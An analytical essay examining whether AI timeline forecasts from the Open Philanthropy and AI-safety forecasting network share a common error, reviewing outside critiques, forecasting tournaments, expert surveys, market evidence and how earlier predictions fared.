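| Forecaster | Personal error | Forecast with no shared error | Forecast with a shared error of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 years too early | 2028 | 2043 |
| Ben | 5 years too early | 2035 | 2050 |
| Chloe | 2 years too late | 2042 | 2057 |
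| Dev | 15 years too late | 2055 | 2070 |

The forecasts span 27 years in both columns, so Ana and Dev could have the same argument in either case. The average forecast is exactly right when there is no shared error, but the shared error makes every forecast too late, even Ana's, which is the earliest.

If p and c are the standard deviations of the personal and shared parts, the error correlation is

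r = c² / (c² + p²)

We can estimate p from the spread of the forecasts, but not c. Suppose p is 12 years. Then r is 0.2 if c is 6 years, 0.5 if c is 12 years, and 0.8 if c is 24 years. All three are compatible with the same published forecasts, so we can't determine r by measuring the network's disagreements, however carefully we do it.

Defenders are right that, for a given shared error, more disagreement means a lower correlation. If c is 12 years, raising p from 12 to 24 lowers r from 0.5 to 0.2, and the effective number for ten forecasts doubles from 1.8 to 3.6. But the correlation falls only because each forecaster has become less accurate. The typical error of their average rises from about 12.6 years to 14.2, so the higher effective number is no reason to trust the group more.

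### What the disagreement does establish

The disagreements are strong evidence that nobody enforced an official date. The case for long timelines at Epoch, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded, came from its leaders. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to explain why AGI might take another three decades, and Patel introduced them as having previously run Epoch. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI sooner, told Cotra for years that her dates were too late. She acknowledged in 2023 that his views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers, and Karnofsky later said much the same about his own exchange with Kokotajlo.

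The disputes also show that forecasters had several methods to choose from. Erdil's revenue trend and his comparison with brains are two ways to estimate a date, and METR's task measurements are a third. Someone can reject one of these methods and still use the others, so it is less likely that a single mistake has spoiled every forecast. However, all three assume that AI will keep improving as companies spend more on computing.

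Two insiders who doubted that assumption disagreed about the direction of the shared error and moved their dates in opposite directions. Yudkowsky thought that Cotra's framework was wrong and that new methods would bring AGI sooner than she forecast. Erdil gave the framework an even chance of being wrong, in which case he thought AGI would take much longer.

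## Criticism from outside and what it changed

Outsiders are more likely than members of the network to notice a mistake that all the members share. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from economists and philosophers and gave prizes to people who disagreed with it, and the AI Futures Project pays readers who find errors in its work. But an organization can collect criticism without changing its estimates, so we also need to look at what changed in response.

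In 2020 the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished two ways a group can lose touch with outside views. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear those views, perhaps because everyone they read thinks alike. Members of an echo chamber may hear them often but have learned to distrust the people who hold them. A bubble is fairly easy to burst, since one skeptical economist with a good argument may be enough. The same economist can make an echo chamber worse if its members expect outsiders to attack them out of ignorance or self-interest, because every attack then seems to confirm that expectation.

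Four questions help to tell whether either description fits the network:

- Did its members seek outside criticism?
- Did they hear it, in the sense of answering the actual objections?
- Did they discredit the critics instead of answering them?
- Did their estimates move?

Nguyen's distinction doesn't require the last question, but it matters because a shared error persists until somebody corrects it, even if the discussion is polite. Unchanged estimates don't prove that anyone has a closed mind, since the critics may be wrong. Giving a source little weight for reasons that anyone can check, as Todd did when he cited the superforecasters' poor record on computing power, doesn't count as discrediting it.

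### What the commissioned reviewers said

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth examined whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year before 2100. The report matters for timelines, although it isn't one itself, because Cotra defined TAI by its effect on growth. Her definition, quoted in a comment in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, is software that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable. A reviewer who thinks AI can't speed up growth that much doubts that TAI in Cotra's sense will arrive at all, however capable AI becomes.

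In its summary of the report, Open Philanthropy thanked four economists for comments and six other people for reviewing drafts in depth. The six included David Roodman, who had written the foundation's own projection of the world economy, and Carl Shulman, who also had links to it. Karnofsky had prompted the investigation and Cotra had guided it throughout.

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, praised the report's balance and clarity but thought 30% growth "very unlikely". The report argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones replied that this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was really 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year plausible. History firmly supports only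 a rise of about three percentage points.

He also calculated that 30% annual growth would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (700 times, at exactly 30%). American incomes today are only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving, so the economy would have to repeat all the progress in human history several times over within a generation.

Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks limit the gains from automation. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on things still hard to produce. Self-driving cars would save the cost of a driver, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

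Another economist who reviewed the report explained how this effect slows growth. Suppose productivity rises by 50% a year in one half of the economy and 10% in the other. Overall growth starts at 30%. As the first half's products become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and once that share falls to a tenth, growth is only 14%. The reviewer also expected people to work much less, and put the chance of explosive growth, even if AI could replace humans in every task, at roughly zero for output and perhaps 20% for productivity.

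In his response to Jones, Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to the starting figure and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He also argued that some very large gains need little new infrastructure. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year. Bringing everyone to that level within 18 years would take about 30% annual growth.

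The other economist answered that argument too. Jeff Bezos may have 60,000 times an ordinary professor's wealth, but he doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Very rich people spend their money on things like hand-made suits, which take a lot of labor and are hard to mass-produce. The reviewer conceded that billions of people are still poor, so demand might not become a limit for a long time.

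In response to the reviews, Davidson mostly changed the report's framing. He rewrote the abstract after the second economist complained that he treated explosive growth as the default and asked readers for reasons to doubt it. After another reviewer's comments, he broadened the central argument from capital and labor alone to any input that an economy can accumulate. He still thought explosive growth was much more likely than the two skeptical economists did. But one reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the material, found his assessment "quite reasonable".

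Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of the semi-informative priors report, including one from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser and one from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A critic later described these reviews as strongly negative. Davidson disagreed, because the reviewers had objected to the precision of his numbers and his use of a single probability measure, not to his estimate being too high or too low. Halpern had also called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate the date of AGI.

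Davidson was right that these objections don't favor an earlier or a later date, but they do affect how confident anyone should be. Under the reviewers' approach, the report might have given the probability of AGI by 2100 as a range of, say, 5% to 40%, instead of 20%. Anyone who worries that the network's forecasts are falsely precise would consider that a fairly important criticism.

Davidson thought the growth reviews had been useful. He said the foundation had worried that it was missing some big consideration, but after the reviews it knew why certain experts still disagreed, and its staff knew the arguments well enough to defend their position against those experts. Review of this kind is good at finding missing arguments but does less to correct an author's probabilities, because the author still decides which arguments are stronger.

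I don't think Davidson should have moved his published number towards the reviewers' just because they were economists. Deferring to them would have made the report harder to combine with other forecasts. But if someone summarizes the report and mentions that outside economists reviewed it without saying what they concluded, readers will probably count the reviews in its favor, even though two of the economists thought its main scenario very unlikely.

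### Prizes for disagreeing

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy opened its essay contest on AI timelines and risk, which it described as the successor to a larger competition that ended when the Future Fund, an FTX charity, collapsed (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Jason Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Six winners received between $25,000 and $50,000 each, for a total of $225,000.

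Of the six winning essays, only one, which received $50,000, is mainly about timelines. It argues that investors in financial markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. The other five are about how dangerous AI will be. Their topics include whether AI systems would learn to deceive the people training them and what we can learn from evolution about a sudden leap in AI abilities.

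The foundation also awarded a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". By then the institute was already a grantee of the foundation.

Yudkowsky complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had "predictably" given all the money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He called these "two Stalins" critiques, after an old joke that the only safe way to criticize Stalin is to say the country needs two of him. In his view, the foundation was already too relaxed about AI and rewarded critics who told it to relax further.

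He was right about the direction. The contest's organizer, replying to a reader, agreed that the winning entries were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges were, and said this was unsurprising because the judges were looking for the best challenges to their views. That explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction. None of the judges gave AGI even a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, so an essay making a strong case for 2030 would have challenged them all.

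If each winner had been equally likely to take either side, all six would have taken the same side about one time in 32. But nobody has published how many of the 135 entrants argued for earlier dates or greater danger. If hardly any did, the judges may have had few such entries to choose from. The contest is very weak evidence of bias about timelines, because that evidence consists of one essay and one tournament.

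The organizer had worried about groupthink before the contest closed. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the foundation's basic worldview, and he feared that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. The foundation considered outside judges but decided against them, because the aim was to change its own staff's minds and an outsider couldn't easily tell what would do that.

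The contest apparently didn't change the foundation's views much. Schukraft, the organizer, said he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. Readers asked which arguments had changed anyone's probabilities and by how much, but the announcement gave no such details, so outsiders can't tell what the foundation learned from the essays it paid for. Schukraft also warned that the judges had rewarded some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected, and that another panel might reasonably have picked different winners.

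### A physicist checks the AI 2027 model

The best-documented case of uninvited criticism began in 2025, when a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind the *AI 2027* timelines model. Titotal did this in their spare time and had no special expertise in AI. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked a draft of the critique for factual errors before titotal published it.

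The most striking fault concerned the version of the model in which progress speeds up. AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of work. From 15 minutes that takes ten doublings, or 29 months. If AI could only manage tasks of 15 *nanoseconds* today, it would need 36 more doublings, yet they would add only 15 months. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would add more than 13 years.

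These figures leave out AI's help with its own development. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with the nanosecond start, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The authors had given this accelerating curve roughly 40% of the probability and hadn't allowed for any uncertainty in the 10% figure.

titotal also found that the model exaggerated how much AI was already speeding up research. Running it backwards implied that AI progress was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the authors had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. The write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used the authors' own guesses of when AI would master the test. And a widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the model at all.

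Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo and awarded titotal $500 under the project's reward program for finding mistakes. They accepted that the graph misrepresented the model and dropped one argument for accelerating progress, which titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion, if anything. They also agreed that the research test perhaps shouldn't be in the model, and promised to explain more clearly that progress speeds up even in their "exponential" version once AI starts helping with research.

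They rejected the conclusion that the model was too weak to use and called it the best available. They admitted that their particular curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought accelerating progress quite plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also defended adjusting inputs by judgment, since nobody has data on everything that matters. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

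That last admission supports titotal's deeper point that the data can settle very little. titotal drew six curves that each fit the past reasonably well if you accept a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data. The dates they give for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. One of the model's defenders asked which less shoddy model people should base their decisions on instead. titotal declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. I find this answer respectable, but funders and governments still have to decide how much to spend this year.

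It is harder to tell whether the critique changed the forecast. Before titotal published it, Lifland had already released an update that did allow for uncertainty in the 10% figure, with medians of 2029 and 2030. According to the original reply, the critique wouldn't significantly change the authors' overall median, but the reply was later edited to say that changes made in response to the critique plausibly would.

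The reply also hardly addressed titotal's section on how AI speeds up research, because the authors hadn't had time to look at it closely. The project's new model, published that December, revised this part of the calculation, which moved the date by about two years. Titotal, an outsider, had criticized this part of the model six months earlier, but the authors may have found the problems themselves.

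### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because companies have to turn better methods into reliable products and people then have to reorganize their work around them.

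The AI Futures Project took the essay seriously. Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, published a rebuttal, and later in 2025 members of the two groups put out a joint statement. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into wide use soon. They still disagreed about how likely that scenario was.

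This exchange clarified the dispute, but it is hard to trace any change in forecast dates to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption closely resembles one that Jones had made to Open Philanthropy four years earlier, when he wrote about the cost of replacing equipment and the resistance of people whose skills lose their value. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists, reached the point in a different way from Jones, an economist.

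Slow adoption deserves more attention than it gets in the network's models, which mostly estimate when AI will be able to do something. If adoption takes 20 years, a forecast of AGI by 2035 could be right even though a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) by the same year was far too early.

### Do forecasters dismiss contrary experts?

Some critics think these exchanges are exceptions. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, accuses effective altruists of driving past one warning after another. It gives three main examples:

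- Toby Ord calculated that getting another leap on the scale of a new GPT generation from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would take about a million times as much computing power.
- Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the age of scaling was over.
- In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

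One reader replied that experts who call something "unlikely" may still give it a chance of 10% or more, and that this is plenty to justify work on AI safety. Another doubted that the word was that informative, because people attach very different numbers to it. The first reader also agreed with the essay that effective altruists expect AGI too soon, but thought its evidence was too weak to support such a confident conclusion.

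The reply is a good defence of working on AI safety, but it doesn't defend the network's dates. A forecaster who puts the median for automated coding around 2030 is claiming much more than a 10% chance. If most experts doubt that current methods can get to AGI, that forecaster should explain why those experts are wrong, and the reply contains no such explanation.

Some of the essay's evidence looks weaker now. The essay mocked Dario Amodei for predicting in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, was writing over 80% of the company's merged code. That figure is self-reported and covers only Anthropic, so Amodei's prediction still failed for code in general, but he was closer than the essay suggests.

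A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made the broader accusation that inviting criticism can make a group more closed, because members engage with a few token critics, feel open-minded, and become more confident in what they already believed. The critic also said that the criticism members take seriously tends to suggest small changes, that they dismiss people such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun with hand-waving, and that some members try to humiliate those who disagree. This critic put the chance of AGI by 2030 far below 0.1%, a more extreme forecast than the ones being criticized.

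The accusation is hard to test, but it has some merit. The contest fits it fairly well, since the foundation paid $225,000 for disagreement and the organizer reported little change. The response to titotal is a weaker example, because titotal attacked the model's whole structure and the authors thought their median might move as a result.

The clearest breakdown of trust was with Yudkowsky, who was hardly an outsider. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that his attack on bio anchors had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy. He had expected this and made no further effort because he thought the organization was beyond repair. Another commenter remembered hearing Open Philanthropy staff speak dismissively of MIRI once or twice. When people on both sides expect not to be heard, they stop explaining themselves, and a group can become an echo chamber without anyone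 intending it. Karnofsky's long public replies to Yudkowsky are evidence that Open Philanthropy had not become one.

Forecasters plainly heard the main objections and answered many of them well, but seem to have given them little weight. That complaint seems more accurate than calling them an "epistemic bubble" or an "echo chamber". People in an epistemic bubble wouldn't have heard the objections. Members of an echo chamber would have learned to ignore their critics, whereas Open Philanthropy published hostile reviews alongside its reports and paid some of its critics.

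### Can paid criticism count as external?

A funder that pays for criticism chooses the critics and their questions, but paid criticism can still come from outside. Jones's review was external by the definition of independence that matters here. He had already set out his argument about bottlenecks in a 2017 paper with two other economists, so Open Philanthropy's request can't have produced it. The argument also relied on the history of economic growth, not on brain comparisons or trends in computing, so his mistakes would probably have different causes from Cotra's.

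The contest is a weaker example of outside criticism because, although anyone could enter, insiders read all the entries and picked the six they found most useful. The winning essays are therefore a sample of the criticism that Open Philanthropy's staff could recognize as good. We might learn more about what the foundation was missing from the entries that didn't win.

Invited reviewers can also miss errors that an uninvited reader finds. *AI 2027* said that hundreds of people had reviewed it, though some saw only parts, and it still included a graph that didn't come from the model. A year of feedback on Davidson's takeoff model didn't catch its outdated figure for algorithmic progress. People asked to comment on a report usually concentrate on its argument, and few rerun the code or check where each number came from.

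A review is best at reducing shared error when the critic can work directly with the model and doesn't need the authors' approval. titotal could work with the model directly only because the AI Futures Project had published its code. But titotal used METR's measurements, like everyone else, and couldn't have noticed from them alone that METR's curves were slightly too flat.

| Case | Who paid or hosted it | Sought? | Heard? | Critics discredited? | Estimates moved? |
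|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Davidson's 2021 reports | Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes, with published replies | No | Some changes of framing; Davidson still disagreed with the two most skeptical economists |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, which also judged it | Yes | Yes, 135 entries | No | Not by "a ton", according to the organizer |
| titotal on *AI 2027*, 2025 | Unpaid until a $500 reward; posted on the Effective Altruism Forum | Only through a general offer of rewards | Yes, though the reply left one important section for later | No | Several corrections; a change in the median was "plausible" |
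| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Independent of the network | No | Yes, with a rebuttal and a joint statement | No | No change clearly due to it |
| Forum critics of near-term AGI, 2025 | Unpaid; posted on the Effective Altruism Forum | No | Partly | Critics say yes; the replies quoted here answered the arguments | No sign of it |

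## Forecasts from outside the network as a test

If the network shares a bias, forecasters outside it should give different dates, and events should eventually show who was wrong. Both tests are imperfect because most people who forecast AI have read some of the network's reports, and outsiders can make the same mistake as insiders for different reasons.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts belongs to the network, but most of the AI researchers it surveys presumably don't. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 answers after removing those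 from people it had invited by mistake.

Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. From 2016 to 2024, the forecast wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, although only eight years had passed. The 2042 date doesn't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 and 2026.

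When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the researchers' date was 2098, 56 years later than their date for tasks. The date for occupations has also been getting earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap between the answers on tasks and occupations, which makes the survey a poor test of the network's forecasts. The researchers' dates for tasks are close to many of the network's, but their dates for occupations are later than almost all of them.

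Critics also worry that the people who reply may not be representative. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect AGI before 2045, and 13% of that half answer the survey, compared with 7% of the others. The response rate is then 10%, and 65% of the answers give a date before 2045. AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare in 2023 had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics it can look up, but those don't include the opinions of people who didn't reply.

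Surveys of AI researchers could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. People at those companies might well have given earlier dates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

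An older AI Impacts analysis of published predictions similarly found that people who worked specifically on AGI expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. They may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they already thought AGI was close. The result of a comparison with "AI researchers" therefore depends on which researchers the organizers include.

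The wider field doesn't reject the network's arguments, though. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents thought an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

A survey with no known link to the network produced much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to AI papers. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The sample was small, and AGI was loosely defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person.

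### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions well in many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

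The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the median expert said 2046. Hadshar notes that only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered, and that just nine of the experts specialized in AI.

Superforecasters' answers also depended on how the question defined advanced AI. They gave one version even odds by 2060. But in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that changes the economy as profoundly.

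Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, according to Schukraft, but ideas from the network still reached the participants. Each team summarized its reasoning, and some summaries cited Cotra's revised date, Karnofsky's probabilities, the Metaculus forecast and the AI Impacts survey. One team thought it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for a long time.

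The superforecasters had read some of the network's work, so they were not isolated from it. But they still gave later dates than the network did, which is better evidence of independent judgment than agreement would have been.

### The 2026 panel

Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. The institute questioned the panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

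These dates are conditional on arrival before 2100, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. An 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 given that condition, imply a 40% overall chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050. This calculation is approximate because the medians may come from different people. The definition is also demanding, since AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

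The panel's experts disagree widely, which a single median does not show. In 2025, the institute asked them how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

Superforecasters no longer stand out as the group with late dates. Their date was 14 years later than the experts' in the 2022 tournament, but three years earlier than the experts' in 2026. The questions and the people differed, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure whether anyone changed their mind.

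### What interest rates imply

Bond investors have no ties to the network, and most have probably never heard of it. They also lose money if they are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH*, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow tried to infer these investors' views on AI. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. The essay shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, but they had written it before they received the prize.

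People who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. They will save less and try to borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation). The essay concluded that long-term real rates were too low for markets to be expecting either outcome within 30 years.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect should be. Let q be the chance that AI makes everyone either vastly richer or dead within T years. A bond that pays out after T years is then worth having only in the remaining cases, so its price is multiplied by 1 − q. The yearly interest rate rises by

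−ln(1 − q) / T

A 50% chance adds about 2.3 percentage points to 30-year interest rates, and a 20% chance adds about 0.7. If investors had shared the bio anchors forecast of about 46% by 2050 when Cotra published it in 2020, that belief should have added about two points to 30-year rates.

An effect of two points would be hard to miss, but the effects of government borrowing, central bank policy and an aging population could easily hide one of 0.7. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors didn't think transformative AI was more likely than not within 30 years. They are weak evidence about whether investors gave it a 10% or 20% chance.

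One reply is that AI could push rates down by making people save more, because workers who expect to lose their wages may want to own as much capital as possible before that happens. Another is that investors may be wrong, and that people who know better have little reason to bet against them. A bet on higher long-term rates can take decades to pay off, and by then the winner may have died or become so rich that the extra money makes little difference.

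Some anecdotal evidence suggests that markets underestimated the pace of AI progress. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* said Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned outsized returns by betting on faster progress than markets expected. The commenter gave no figures, and a few good years of investing don't show that 30-year bonds have the wrong price.

| Group | Milestone | Median date | Ties to the network |
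|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | One system meets four conditions | 2060 | Some teams cited its forecasts |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2046 | The same |
| Bond investors, 2023 | AI makes people vastly richer or kills them | More than 30 years away, if the essay is right | None |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | AI Impacts ran the survey |
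| Panel experts, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Open Philanthropy funded the panel |
| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | None known |

The forecast dates don't line up by closeness to the network, as they roughly should if contact with it pulled forecasts in one direction. The bond investors and the Cybernews respondents have the fewest ties to it, yet one group's dates are among the latest and the other's are among the earliest. The milestone being forecast and the year the question was asked probably explain more of the differences.

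### The largest training run

Predictions about the years up to 2025 can now be checked. In the same thread, a commenter contrasted two forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Cotra's bio anchors report had projected $1 billion for 2025. The superforecasters, answering two years later, expected $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own comparison, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, confirms the $35 million and the $1 billion. It also gives the superforecasters' expected doubling time for spending as 8.4 years, which would indeed take $35 million to about $300 million by 2050. The tournament's experts expected $60 million in 2024, and Hadshar reports that Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already that high.

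Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Cotra had projected about twice that for 2025. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was one-fourteenth of Epoch AI's estimate, and one training run passed their figure for 2050 about 25 years early. If costs keep rising on trend, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, about two years later than Cotra projected. In 2022, she had lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025, a change in the right direction.

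Epoch belongs to the network, so its estimate of Grok 4's cost isn't an independent check on the forecasts. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways and got $490 million both times, but both calculations use the same estimate of computing time, which relies on xAI's often vague public statements. Even so, the result seems robust. If we double the superforecasters' figure to $70 million to allow for the extra year, Epoch would have to have overstated the cost almost twofold for the two forecasts to be equally far off in proportion.

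Many of the forecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. One team wrote that its higher estimates came from people who followed Cotra in expecting rapid growth. The forecasters would have done better on this question by deferring to the network. The experts' forecasts for 2030 started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, so hearing from people outside the network made the experts' forecasts worse.

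The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. Their answers implied that the computation needed for a fixed result would halve every 1.6 years, whereas she had assumed two to three and a half years. Epoch's estimate from past data was about nine months. The comparison is rough because the tournament asked only about image recognition, but the outsiders were closer on the input that contributed most to making the bio anchors date too late.

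### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had resolved. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on three standard benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

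| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In the thread, Yudkowsky wrote that superforecasters had given gold by 2025 a 1% chance. A commenter replied that they must have given it at least 5%, because the tournament report listed 2025 as their 5th percentile, the year by which they saw a 5% chance. The institute later put the figure at 2.3%. On any of these numbers, the superforecasters were badly surprised when AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

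People in the network were surprised too. According to the same commenter, Paul Christiano had given the event an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano's forecast was almost the same as that of the tournament's AI experts.

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column suggests that the results were about 65 times more likely on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. But this counts four signs of rapid progress in language models as four separate pieces of evidence. If they amount to only one, the ratio is about 3 to 1, the average for a single question, which still supports the experts' view.

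Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters had applied the usually sound rule that "nothing ever happens". Their record on climate technology doesn't fit that explanation. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to collect 0.32 million tons in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

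In both groups, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat the trend. This is mildly encouraging for models that extrapolate computing power or task lengths, at least for forecasts a few years ahead.

### Which way the forecasts were wrong

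Most forecasts made between 2020 and 2022 underestimated AI progress, including those by researchers, superforecasters and Christiano. Cotra somewhat overestimated spending but underestimated progress in algorithms. Outsiders also underestimated progress, often by more than the network did, so the network can't have been the main source of the error. If its members had moved their forecasts of spending and test results towards the superforecasters', most of those forecasts would have become less accurate.

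This is better evidence that the old dates were too late than that they were too early, but it doesn't show that today's dates are also too late. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts of the MATH benchmark, wrote in the thread that basically everyone was surprised by the first results, but that the better forecasters adjusted quickly and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. Someone who now subtracts ten years from every forecast may be correcting the old error a second time.

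*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of 2025, has so far been too fast. Gradings published in 2026 put actual progress at 65% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the grading. At those rates, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take between two years and three months and a little over three years. That is a small error by the standards of this field. But the gradings cover only the scenario's first months, so they can't test its most important claim, that AI will greatly speed up its own development from 2027.

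### Karnofsky's revision

In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance at about 50% by 2060. Four years later, in the thread, he put it at over 50% by about 2031, which moved his median about 29 years earlier. His estimate for 2036 rose from at least 10% to over 50%, a level he had once said he would have a hard time understanding.

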